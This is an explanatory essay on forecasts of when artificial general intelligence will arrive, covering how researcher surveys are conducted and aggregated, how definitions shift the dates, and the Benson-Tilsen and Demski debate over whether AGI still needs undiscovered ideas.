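# When will general AI arrive? The case for a 40-to-50-year horizon, and how sure any date can be

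## What a forecast of general AI claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have pursued it for decades, and many of the largest AI companies now name it as their goal. Nobody knows when it will arrive. As of late 2026, forecasts of the date, known in the field as timelines, range from a year or two away to well past 2100. Several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. Large panels of researchers and forecasters mostly give dates from the 2030s to about 2050, and a longer forecast puts it 40 to 50 years away, between 2066 and 2076. These forecasts influence decisions about regulation, research funding and careers. They are easy to misread because two people whose dates are decades apart may be predicting different events.

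"When will AGI arrive?" combines at least four questions. The first is when machines will be able to do any task that a person can do. The second is when they will be able to do whole jobs, which involve many tasks and depend on context that nobody writes down. The third is when firms will actually use these systems, which requires buying them, trusting them and reorganising around them. The fourth is when AI will change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress.

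In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it begins to transform society. They point out that a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. The time between these stages is uncertain. After American manufacturers first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

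Some of the most striking forecast dates apply only to a narrow set of tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That would matter a great deal, but it concerns one kind of project in one field, so reading it as "AGI in 2028" goes beyond the forecast.

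### The bar and the date

OpenAI describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. This definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much stricter test. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

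The forecasting website Metaculus has a four-part test for general AI that includes handling physical objects. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this test is both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do remote office jobs might fail because robotics lags behind, but an AI could also pass without being able to pursue a long project or have a new scientific idea.

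On a loose reading of the term, some people think general AI already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at the level of a well-trained person. The poll was small, and 5.9% said that superintelligence exists too, so some respondents were probably interpreting the terms broadly.

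The best-known academic surveys use a different term, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled published AI researchers about it since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey also covered the *full automation of labour*, the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

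In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The new dates were 2042 and 2098, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

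This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may have pictured physical work in one question and not in the other. Thinking first about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, may have pushed their guesses later. Or they may have imagined employers actually adopting the machines, despite the instruction. Even Sarma and colleagues make this last mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question had ruled out. So the gap probably reflects the wording of the questions at least as much as any difference in difficulty. Still, someone citing "what AI researchers expect" can take either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey.

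Even a single label can have several definitions. In a 2019 survey published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant, for most respondents, machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than "every task". Sarma and colleagues define HLMI once as outperforming humans at every task and elsewhere as doing most human professions about as well as a typical human. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the 90th percentile in its main text and "top human performance" in a footnote. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* warns that even the same person often means different things by AGI at different times.

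*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, whatever skills it has. The original definition, which Sarma and colleagues trace to the philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky, was AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a rougher threshold: AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals went wrong. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after AI crosses it are likely to be badly disrupted.

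*Superintelligence* is a step beyond AGI, and usually means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), instead describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of people. How long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence is a separate forecast, and people who agree on when AGI will arrive can differ widely on when superintelligence will follow.

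### What the probabilities say

A forecast of any of these events is best given as a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the event happens in each year or by each year. Here is an invented example for AGI, as of December 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2036 | 32% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2065 | 71% |
| 2076 | 79% |
| 2100 | 88% |
| 2110 | 90% |

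Suppose also that AGI has a 6% chance of arriving in 2028, more than in any other year. Then 2028 is the *mode*, the most likely year. The *median* is 2045, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The *80% interval* runs from the year by which there is a 10% chance of arrival to the year by which there is a 90% chance, here 2028 to 2110. On a graph, the curve rises quickly to its peak and then declines slowly for a century or more. This *long right tail* includes the possibility that AGI never arrives.

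Someone who holds this forecast can say both that AGI "could come in two years" and that it "will probably take decades". The chance that it comes within two years is one in ten, which is a lot for an event of this size. There is also a 68% chance that it takes more than ten years and an even chance that it takes more than nineteen. The chance that it takes a full twenty years is 49%, so the second remark is true only in the ordinary loose sense of "decades". Readers who see the two remarks in different newspapers will think they come from opposing camps.

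Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

The mode, or single most likely year, is most misleading when people treat it as a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a well-known proponent of early dates, has published a distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". According to Ord's Forethought essay, the distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

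Averages are worse because they depend heavily on the tail. Moving the last tenth of the invented forecast a century later makes the average year ten years later but doesn't change the median.

A forecaster's median date can also move later without a change of mind. If 2028 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learnt nothing else, removing the 10% probability given to arrival by then and scaling up the rest puts the new median at about 2050. The date has moved five years in two years, which looks like a retreat but results entirely from the rescaling.

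### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They gave no such instruction for full automation of labour, which may explain a little of the gap between the two dates. A forecast that rests on such an assumption is *conditional*. An *unconditional* forecast has to allow for war, regulation, a financial crash or a deliberate slowdown, each weighted by its probability. Many forecasters publish something in between without saying so. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and they list a technical plateau, tighter credit and public backlash among the things that could make that assumption false.

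If the invented forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2045 assumes undisturbed progress, the risk of disruption has to be accounted for separately. A disruption, such as a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips, might have a one-in-four chance of happening and lower the chance of AGI by 2045 to 20%. The unconditional chance by 2045 is then 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20%, or 42.5%, and the median falls later than 2045, although AGI is no harder to build. Someone who thinks the laboratories would build AGI by 2032 if left alone, but expects governments to stop them, has an early conditional forecast and a late unconditional one.

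The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 2050 for its experts is conditional in another way. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and moves the even-odds year to around 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later. The calculation is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same expert.

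### Who stands where

The early dates come mostly from people who run AI companies or used to work in them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives a range of three to five years and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of superintelligence within "thousands of days". Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 is also in this group. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a slightly later median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a person does, and forecasters on Metaculus gave 2033 in February 2026.

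Three of the forecasts fall in the range of a decade or two. Ord gives 2038, though his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. AI Impacts found 2042 for HLMI, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is somewhat beyond that range.

Until recently, forecasts of about half a century were common. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020, and the researchers AI Impacts polled in 2016 put HLMI at 2061. Neither group's median is that far off now. But by the same rough multiplication, the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still implies about a 40% chance that AGI, on that demanding definition, comes after 2065 or not at all.

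## What surveys of researchers say

In 2016, a horizon of 40 to 50 years was the typical view among AI researchers. Respondents to the first AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2061, 45 years away. By December 2024, the combined answer to the same question was 2042, 18 years away, according to Portfolio (2026). The forecast dates for the full automation of labour have also moved earlier, but they are still much later than those for HLMI.

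| Asked in | 50% year for HLMI | Years away | 50% year for full automation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The first three full-automation dates appear together in a prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, whose writer cites an appendix of the 2023 survey paper. Accounts of the 2022 HLMI date differ by a year. Portfolio gives 2059, but Grace and colleagues write that their 2023 date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the previous one, which puts the 2022 date at 2060. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* also gives 2060. The table uses 2060, following the researchers' own paper, and the one-year difference does not affect the argument.

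Most of the fall came in one jump. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then fell by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by five more in the next 14 months. In 2023 the organisers also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the jump may come from asking different people. That can't be the only cause, because they invited authors from the same six venues in 2024 and both dates moved again.

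Surveys already disagreed before the fall began. Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016, first published in short form in 2014), found a median forecast of an even chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. They polled different people and set a lower bar, roughly the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Still, anyone looking up the experts' view in 2016 could have found either the 2040s or 2061.

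### How thousands of answers become one date

The organisers ask a random half of respondents how many years it will be until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, and ask the rest how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average the probabilities across all the curves for every calendar year. The headline date of 2047 is the year in which the average from the 2023 survey crosses 50%.

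Each of these steps involves a choice. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reexamines the 2023 answers to see how much those choices matter. The raw answers are informative even before any curve-fitting.

| Median answer, October 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
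| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The typical respondent who answered in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, in 2043, while the typical respondent who answered in probabilities put it 40 years away, in 2063. The survey assigned the two forms at random, so both groups should have held much the same views about AI, but the form of the question moved the date by two decades. Earlier analyses of these surveys also found that people who answer in probabilities consistently give later forecasts. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers, and there is no obvious reason to trust one form over the other.

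The choice of curve has little effect on the combined result. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Some fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of nine to one into odds of thousands to one. But Adamczewski got nearly the same combined result using curves that pass through all three points.

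Choosing how to average the curves is harder. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for when full automation reaches a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging the odds also fails, because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such curve pulls the average toward that extreme. The remaining options are the mean of the probabilities, which the survey's own analysts use, and the median, which Adamczewski prefers.

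A confident minority can raise the mean well above the median. When respondents were asked for the chance of full automation within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the mean was 12%. The median therefore gives later dates than the mean for the near future. Further out it gives earlier dates, because a minority who still give very low chances hold the mean down. Adamczewski chose the median mostly for technical convenience, since it gives the same answer whether taken across years or across probabilities, and he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

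His boldest step was to treat HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and merge the answers. He is moderately confident in that step.

| Reading of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

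(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, where the published paper has 2116.)

The combined date of 2073 falls inside the window of 2066 to 2076. It comes from the same answers as 2047, so a writer can accurately cite the survey in support of either date. Adamczewski recommends quoting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of the middle date.

Even that understates how much the researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%. When they were asked about full automation, meaning that machines will be able to do every job, by 2080 or 2100, their answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. An average of about 50% therefore describes almost nobody's opinion.

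### Why every job comes so long after every task

In the 2024 survey, the date by which AI could do every occupation is 56 years later than the date by which it could do every task. The gap has shrunk from 104 years in the 2022 survey, but it is still far too large for two events that are so closely related logically.

Respondents may have pictured physical work in only one of the questions, or thinking about particular jobs first may have made them more cautious, but these explanations are guesses. The forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the organisers asked some participants the HLMI question and others the full-automation question. Nobody had to give both dates and notice that they clashed, which makes any of these explanations more plausible. According to Portfolio, the organisers still can't say why the gap is so large, though they think differences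 in definitions and wording account for part of it.

Journalists tend to explain the gap in terms of adoption. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, which reports the 2023 figures for full automation as a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, says that machines able to outdo people at any task won't necessarily make all jobs disappear at once. That is true, but the respondents were supposed to judge only whether machines could do the work.

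Taken literally, both questions require more than AGI, since "every task" includes plumbing and nursing. AGI should therefore arrive no later than either event. If both sets of answers could be taken at face value, the earlier limit, 2042, would be the one to use, but they can't. Respondents who gave an early date for HLMI may have been picturing an excellent chatbot, which is much less than the definition requires. Those who had just thought about surgeons and truck drivers may have better understood what they were being asked to predict.

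Adamczewski merges the two sets of answers, which is a fair way to handle their inconsistency. It stops people from picking the date they like, which matters because he found that the press and other users had reported the HLMI result far more widely than the full-automation one. But combining inconsistent answers doesn't make the result likely to be right. If most of the gap comes from respondents thinking about robots, the HLMI date is the better guide to AGI. If it comes from careless reading of "every task", the later answers deserve more weight. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is correct.

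### A newer panel with a stricter test

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group who answer new questions each month. It includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. The round on AGI ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so its answers are about sixteen months newer than the latest from AI Impacts.

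The median expert's answers imply even odds of agreement that AGI exists by about 2057 or 2058. The median expert gave an 80% chance that agreement comes before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. The overall chance for a given year is 80% of the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, which corresponds to a date about halfway between 2050 and 2065.

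This figure is only approximate, not least because it draws a straight line between two points where the true curve probably bends.

A bigger uncertainty is that the panel forecast when more than half its members will *agree* that AGI exists, not when it will arrive. Agreement could come years after arrival, because someone has to check the system against every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale at a limited price, so a model that a company kept for its own use would not count, however capable. This suggests that the capability itself would come somewhat before 2057. The panel could also declare AGI too soon, after an impressive product launch, but that seems less likely with so strict a test.

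Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047, only three years earlier than the experts. This closeness is mildly reassuring because one group was chosen for forecasting records and the other for knowledge of AI, but both read the same news, so their estimates are not fully independent.

The panel's members may also expect drastic change before they expect to agree on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave level 9 or 10 a 35% chance, yet their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but the gap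 fits with how demanding the AGI test is.

The impact question is also the first that the institute has asked the panel twice. Over nine months, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among returning experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. There are no comparable repeat results for the AGI date.

The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) disagreed as widely as those in the AI Impacts surveys. The paper found that about half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or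 less. Murphy and colleagues also report that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the warnings by heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence.

### Who answers and who doesn't

In 2024 the AI Impacts team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 replies. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation, and that they would have answered differently.

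Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to criticism of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey covered dangers. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also says that low response rates are normal for very large mailings, citing an analysis that put the expected rate at about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

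These are good replies, but they mostly defend the survey's figures on the risk of extinction. Comparing who responded is more useful for judging the dates. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date earlier, probably by a little. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have shifted the combined date much.

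A more serious gap is at the companies that build the most advanced systems. The organisers found their invitees through six academic venues, and those companies publish there less and less, so their staff are probably under-represented, as Portfolio reports. People at these companies tend to give the earliest dates, so including more of them would presumably have brought the result forward. It is harder to say whether the result would have been more accurate. They see systems before anyone else does, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job building it, and their employers gain when investors believe them. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar worry about the whole field, since people who think AI has great potential are more likely to become AI researchers. That bias would make the dates in every survey of researchers too early. Nobody knows how large either effect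 is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Another weakness of the AI Impacts figures is their age. The answers behind the 2042 date were 21 months old when they were published and are now two years old. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 produced much earlier dates. In addition to the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, which adds up to about two-thirds of respondents. The poll is poor evidence for any particular date because it had only 103 respondents and used a much looser definition. It does suggest that a large survey done now would not give a date later than 2042, at least if it used a similarly loose definition.

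None of the survey organisers claims that the forecasts are precise. AI Impacts says that researchers' forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to consider them highly reliable. Todd (2026) also found, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that both experts and superforecasters have tended to underestimate recent progress.

### How much support is left for 2066 to 2076

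The figures that once made half a century the standard answer are out of date. The HLMI dates of 2061 and 2060 came from researchers who had not yet seen ChatGPT. Researchers asked the same question now give a date about 15 years away, so the older dates no longer represent the view of the field.

The 2098 date for full automation of labour does not support the 40-to-50-year forecast either, because it is more than 70 years away and full automation includes physical jobs as well as cognitive ones.

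Adamczewski's 2073 is the only central estimate that falls in the window, and it is fragile. It depends on merging two questions that respondents answered inconsistently, on an averaging method he has little confidence in, and on answers from 2023. Since then, the HLMI date has moved five years earlier and the full-automation date 18 years earlier. If the combined date moved by an amount between those two, it would now fall between 2055 and 2068, mostly before the window. That is a guess from the headline numbers, and a proper reanalysis of the 2024 answers could give a different result.

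Support for the long horizon is stronger in the tails of the forecasts. In the original analysis of the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI didn't reach 80% until 2110, which leaves roughly a third of the probability after 2066. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert implied about a 40% chance that agreed AGI comes after 2065 or not at all. Half of that 40% is the chance of no agreement before 2100, and the other half covers 2066 to 2100. The window of 2066 to 2076 therefore gets about 6% if the probability is spread evenly, and perhaps a little more if it is concentrated in the earlier years. The surveys no longer support naming 2070 as the most likely date, but they do support a 40% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2065, provided that AGI means something as demanding as the panel's definition.

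## The case for half a century: general intelligence needs ideas nobody has yet

Some researchers still expect general AI around 2070 for their own reasons, though surveys no longer put the typical date there. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, gave a median of "2075ish" in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023). He thinks AGI needs several deep ideas that nobody has had yet, and that such ideas come one after another at a pace that money hardly affects.

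Benson-Tilsen's essay gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years of 2023, or by about the mid-2030s, and a 40% to 45% chance of arriving in the 45 or so years after that. Together, these give roughly even odds by 2080. The remaining half or so covers later dates and includes the chance that civilisation collapses and a small chance that humanity agrees not to build AGI for a long time, so his forecast is unconditional. He would have chosen a later median if he had expected a long slump in AI funding, but he thought language models would make too much money for that.

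He considers these numbers tentative and would rather not give any. He says a single probability mixes things he has thought about with things he knows nothing about, such as how many people will be doing original research in 15 years. But in a later comment on the essay, he wrote that he still basically thinks all of it. In July 2025 he debated the question in writing with another researcher, Abram Demski, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (Benson-Tilsen and Demski, 2025). In the comments, he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at around 0.5% to 1%.

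Benson-Tilsen sets a higher bar for AGI than matching skilled people at cognitive work. He means something that transforms the world the way humanity did, by getting better at working things out, working out a great deal, and building powerful things with the results. Demski calls this superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen also said in 2025 that he wouldn't be very surprised to see self-driving cars working soon, or AI replacing some people who manage customer relations. A good deal of automation could therefore come before AGI as he defines it, and his higher bar explains part of the gap between his 2075 and the surveys' 2040s.

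### Why more researchers would barely help

Benson-Tilsen's "conceptual AGI" view is that people will first make AGI by combining some set of significant ideas about intelligence. We already have a few of them, including probability, search, universal computation and gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors. Ideas on this scale come from exceptional thinkers. Many of them also depend on earlier ones, so people can't work on them all at once, as they can with the parts of a large engineering job. He says in the dialogue that most researchers never have an idea of this kind, and that a lucky one has one in a lifetime.

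This view doesn't imply a date, since someone could accept all of it and still believe that we already have the ideas we need. Benson-Tilsen separately believes that we don't, "though not super strongly". In his fullest statement of the argument, from 2025, he says that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which a computer doesn't contain by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have found all or most of them. He concludes that we should be quite uncertain about how much is left, which spreads his forecast over many decades.

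Demski agrees that AGI needs ideas that don't come with computers, but he denies that it must therefore be far off. He argues that the same reasoning would have put the first bridge far in the future until the day somebody built it, and that the odds improve a lot once capable people are trying.

He has a point, because ignorance about how much is left should leave some room for early dates too. Suppose AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, if it hadn't arrived already, and the median arrival date were 2075. The chance of it arriving between July 2025 and the end of 2030 would then be about 7%. Benson-Tilsen's estimate of 0.5% to 1% is much lower. To defend it, he has to be fairly confident that several steps remain, and ignorance alone doesn't justify that confidence.

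### Five arguments for an early date

The essay answers several arguments for expecting AGI soon, including one based on the growth of inputs. The researcher Carl Shulman said in an interview that the computing power spent on machine learning had been growing four times as fast as it had for most of the field's history. If AGI requires some unknown amount of computing power, it is unusually likely to arrive during a period of such fast growth, because more of the possible amounts are reached in that time. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning if every necessary input is growing this way, but he says original thought about intelligence isn't. New researchers mostly scale up, apply and vary existing ideas, and they tend to think alike, so a field ten times larger doesn't make ten times as many independent attempts.

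Demski doesn't rely on computing power alone either. If training runs grew 568-fold by July 2030 and nothing else changed, he would put the chance of superintelligence by then at no more than 10%. His better reply is that AI could make ideas much faster to test. A professor may have a design for a thinking machine that would take graduate students 30 years to build. If AI tools could build it in a few weeks, even without any creativity of their own, people could try every neglected idea in the literature and learn from the failures much sooner. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up the research that matters, but he doubts it will much more than double the pace, because ten times as much spare time doesn't produce ten times as many deep ideas.

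Shulman also argues that with enough computing power we could simulate evolution, which has already produced general intelligence without anyone understanding how. Ajeya Cotra's report on the computing power needed for AGI contains the same idea. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but doesn't think it could happen soon. He expects the first attempts to produce basically nothing, because either life will fail to start or the simulated creatures will never get beyond what the programmers built in. A more detailed simulation would help but would use much more computing power, and the shortcuts that make it feasible may prevent anything interesting from evolving. Evolution also needs a great many generations, which must run one after another.

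One commenter on the dialogue thinks evolution is the wrong comparison because people learn most of what they can do within a single lifetime. On this view, the relevant amount of computing power is one brain's worth, and researchers will be able to afford many experiments at that scale by the 2030s. This is a stronger argument for an early date than simulated evolution, but somebody would still have to discover the learning procedure, which Benson-Tilsen says is missing.

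Many people have a looser intuition that the old obstacles are gone and nothing stands in the way of AGI. Benson-Tilsen answers that a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nothing prevents it from doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that things that grow often succeed unless something blocks them, and that breeders improve animals without understanding how they work. But breeders choose among animals that evolution has already made to work, while AI researchers have no nearly working minds to choose from. Benson-Tilsen says he would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were tinkering with software copies of human brains.

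Another version of this intuition is that so many people are now trying to build AGI that someone is bound to find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen calls this an accounting mistake because it counts understanding that people may gain later as if they already had it.

In the dialogue, Mateusz Bagiński, who had attended an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness of language models that Benson-Tilsen named, but he should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that people trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again. They don't even need to fix every weakness themselves, because an AI that is good enough at research could help with the rest. Bagiński rightly answered in the comments that unlimited attempts show only that the work will succeed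 eventually, not that it has the 60% chance of success by 2030 that Demski had been defending.

People who accept that something is missing often think they know what it is. They suggest, for example, memory, self-play or continual learning (learning that carries on after training ends). Benson-Tilsen objects that each of these names covers both weak and powerful versions of the same thing. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero learnt by playing against copies of itself. A child at play also learns through self-play, but of a far richer kind, and having AlphaZero doesn't put us most of the way to that kind.

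Demski can reply that laboratories have already supplied some missing pieces. A model that only imitates human text is limited by what people write. The training behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, added human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they can in principle go beyond both limits. Demski counts this as one large change every two years. He admits that, at this pace, AI would have to be speeding up the research itself after only one or two more such changes for his early dates to hold.

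The last argument is about Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", his observation that general methods which use more and more computing power end up beating programs into which researchers have written their own knowledge. Benson-Tilsen thinks people misread Sutton when they conclude that only computing power matters now, because somebody still has to invent the general methods. Demski's position in the dialogue is harder to dismiss. He thinks the choice of method has mattered less than people suppose, and that genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, do about as well as deep learning when given similar ingenuity and computing power, though he offers no measurements to support this. If he is right, progress depends less on rare discoveries than on doing ordinary things well.

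### What language models are evidence of

All five arguments stem from a disagreement about how far today's systems have come. If a person talks well about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, we can assume they would recognise its structures in an unfamiliar setting. Benson-Tilsen says we can't assume this of a language model, because its makers have optimised it for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well covered by data. Those tasks leave out much of what reveals understanding. In his view, a language model can't rework its concepts to fit new circumstances as a person does.

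He complains of a "missing update". When language models did impressive things, people rightly concluded that the models were surprisingly general. They should also have concluded that those things take less general intelligence than they had thought.

In the dialogue he describes the missing ability in terms of where ideas come from. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, while language models copy the concept from us. He says an idea can be "originary" even if others had it long ago, as long as the thinker reached it independently.

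Demski agrees that language models do poorly on novel tasks and need far more data than people do, but he thinks both problems are fixable. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a human learner gets, and some of these models have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen responded that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski replied that the budgets were small, and that companies have had little reason so far to use less data.

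Demski and Benson-Tilsen also read the same experiment differently. Researchers trained a language model on only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski takes this as a sign that models can form new concepts, at least a little. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model only attached a label to a concept it already had. Demski worries that "creativity" will always mean whatever AI can't do yet. That worry is fair, since neither of them can define the word precisely.

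Benson-Tilsen made some predictions that could count against his view if they fail. He said in 2025 that over the next few years language models probably won't do insightful science on their own, come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones, or match the models of the time using 300 times less data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000). 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's main evidence, though it also lists four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

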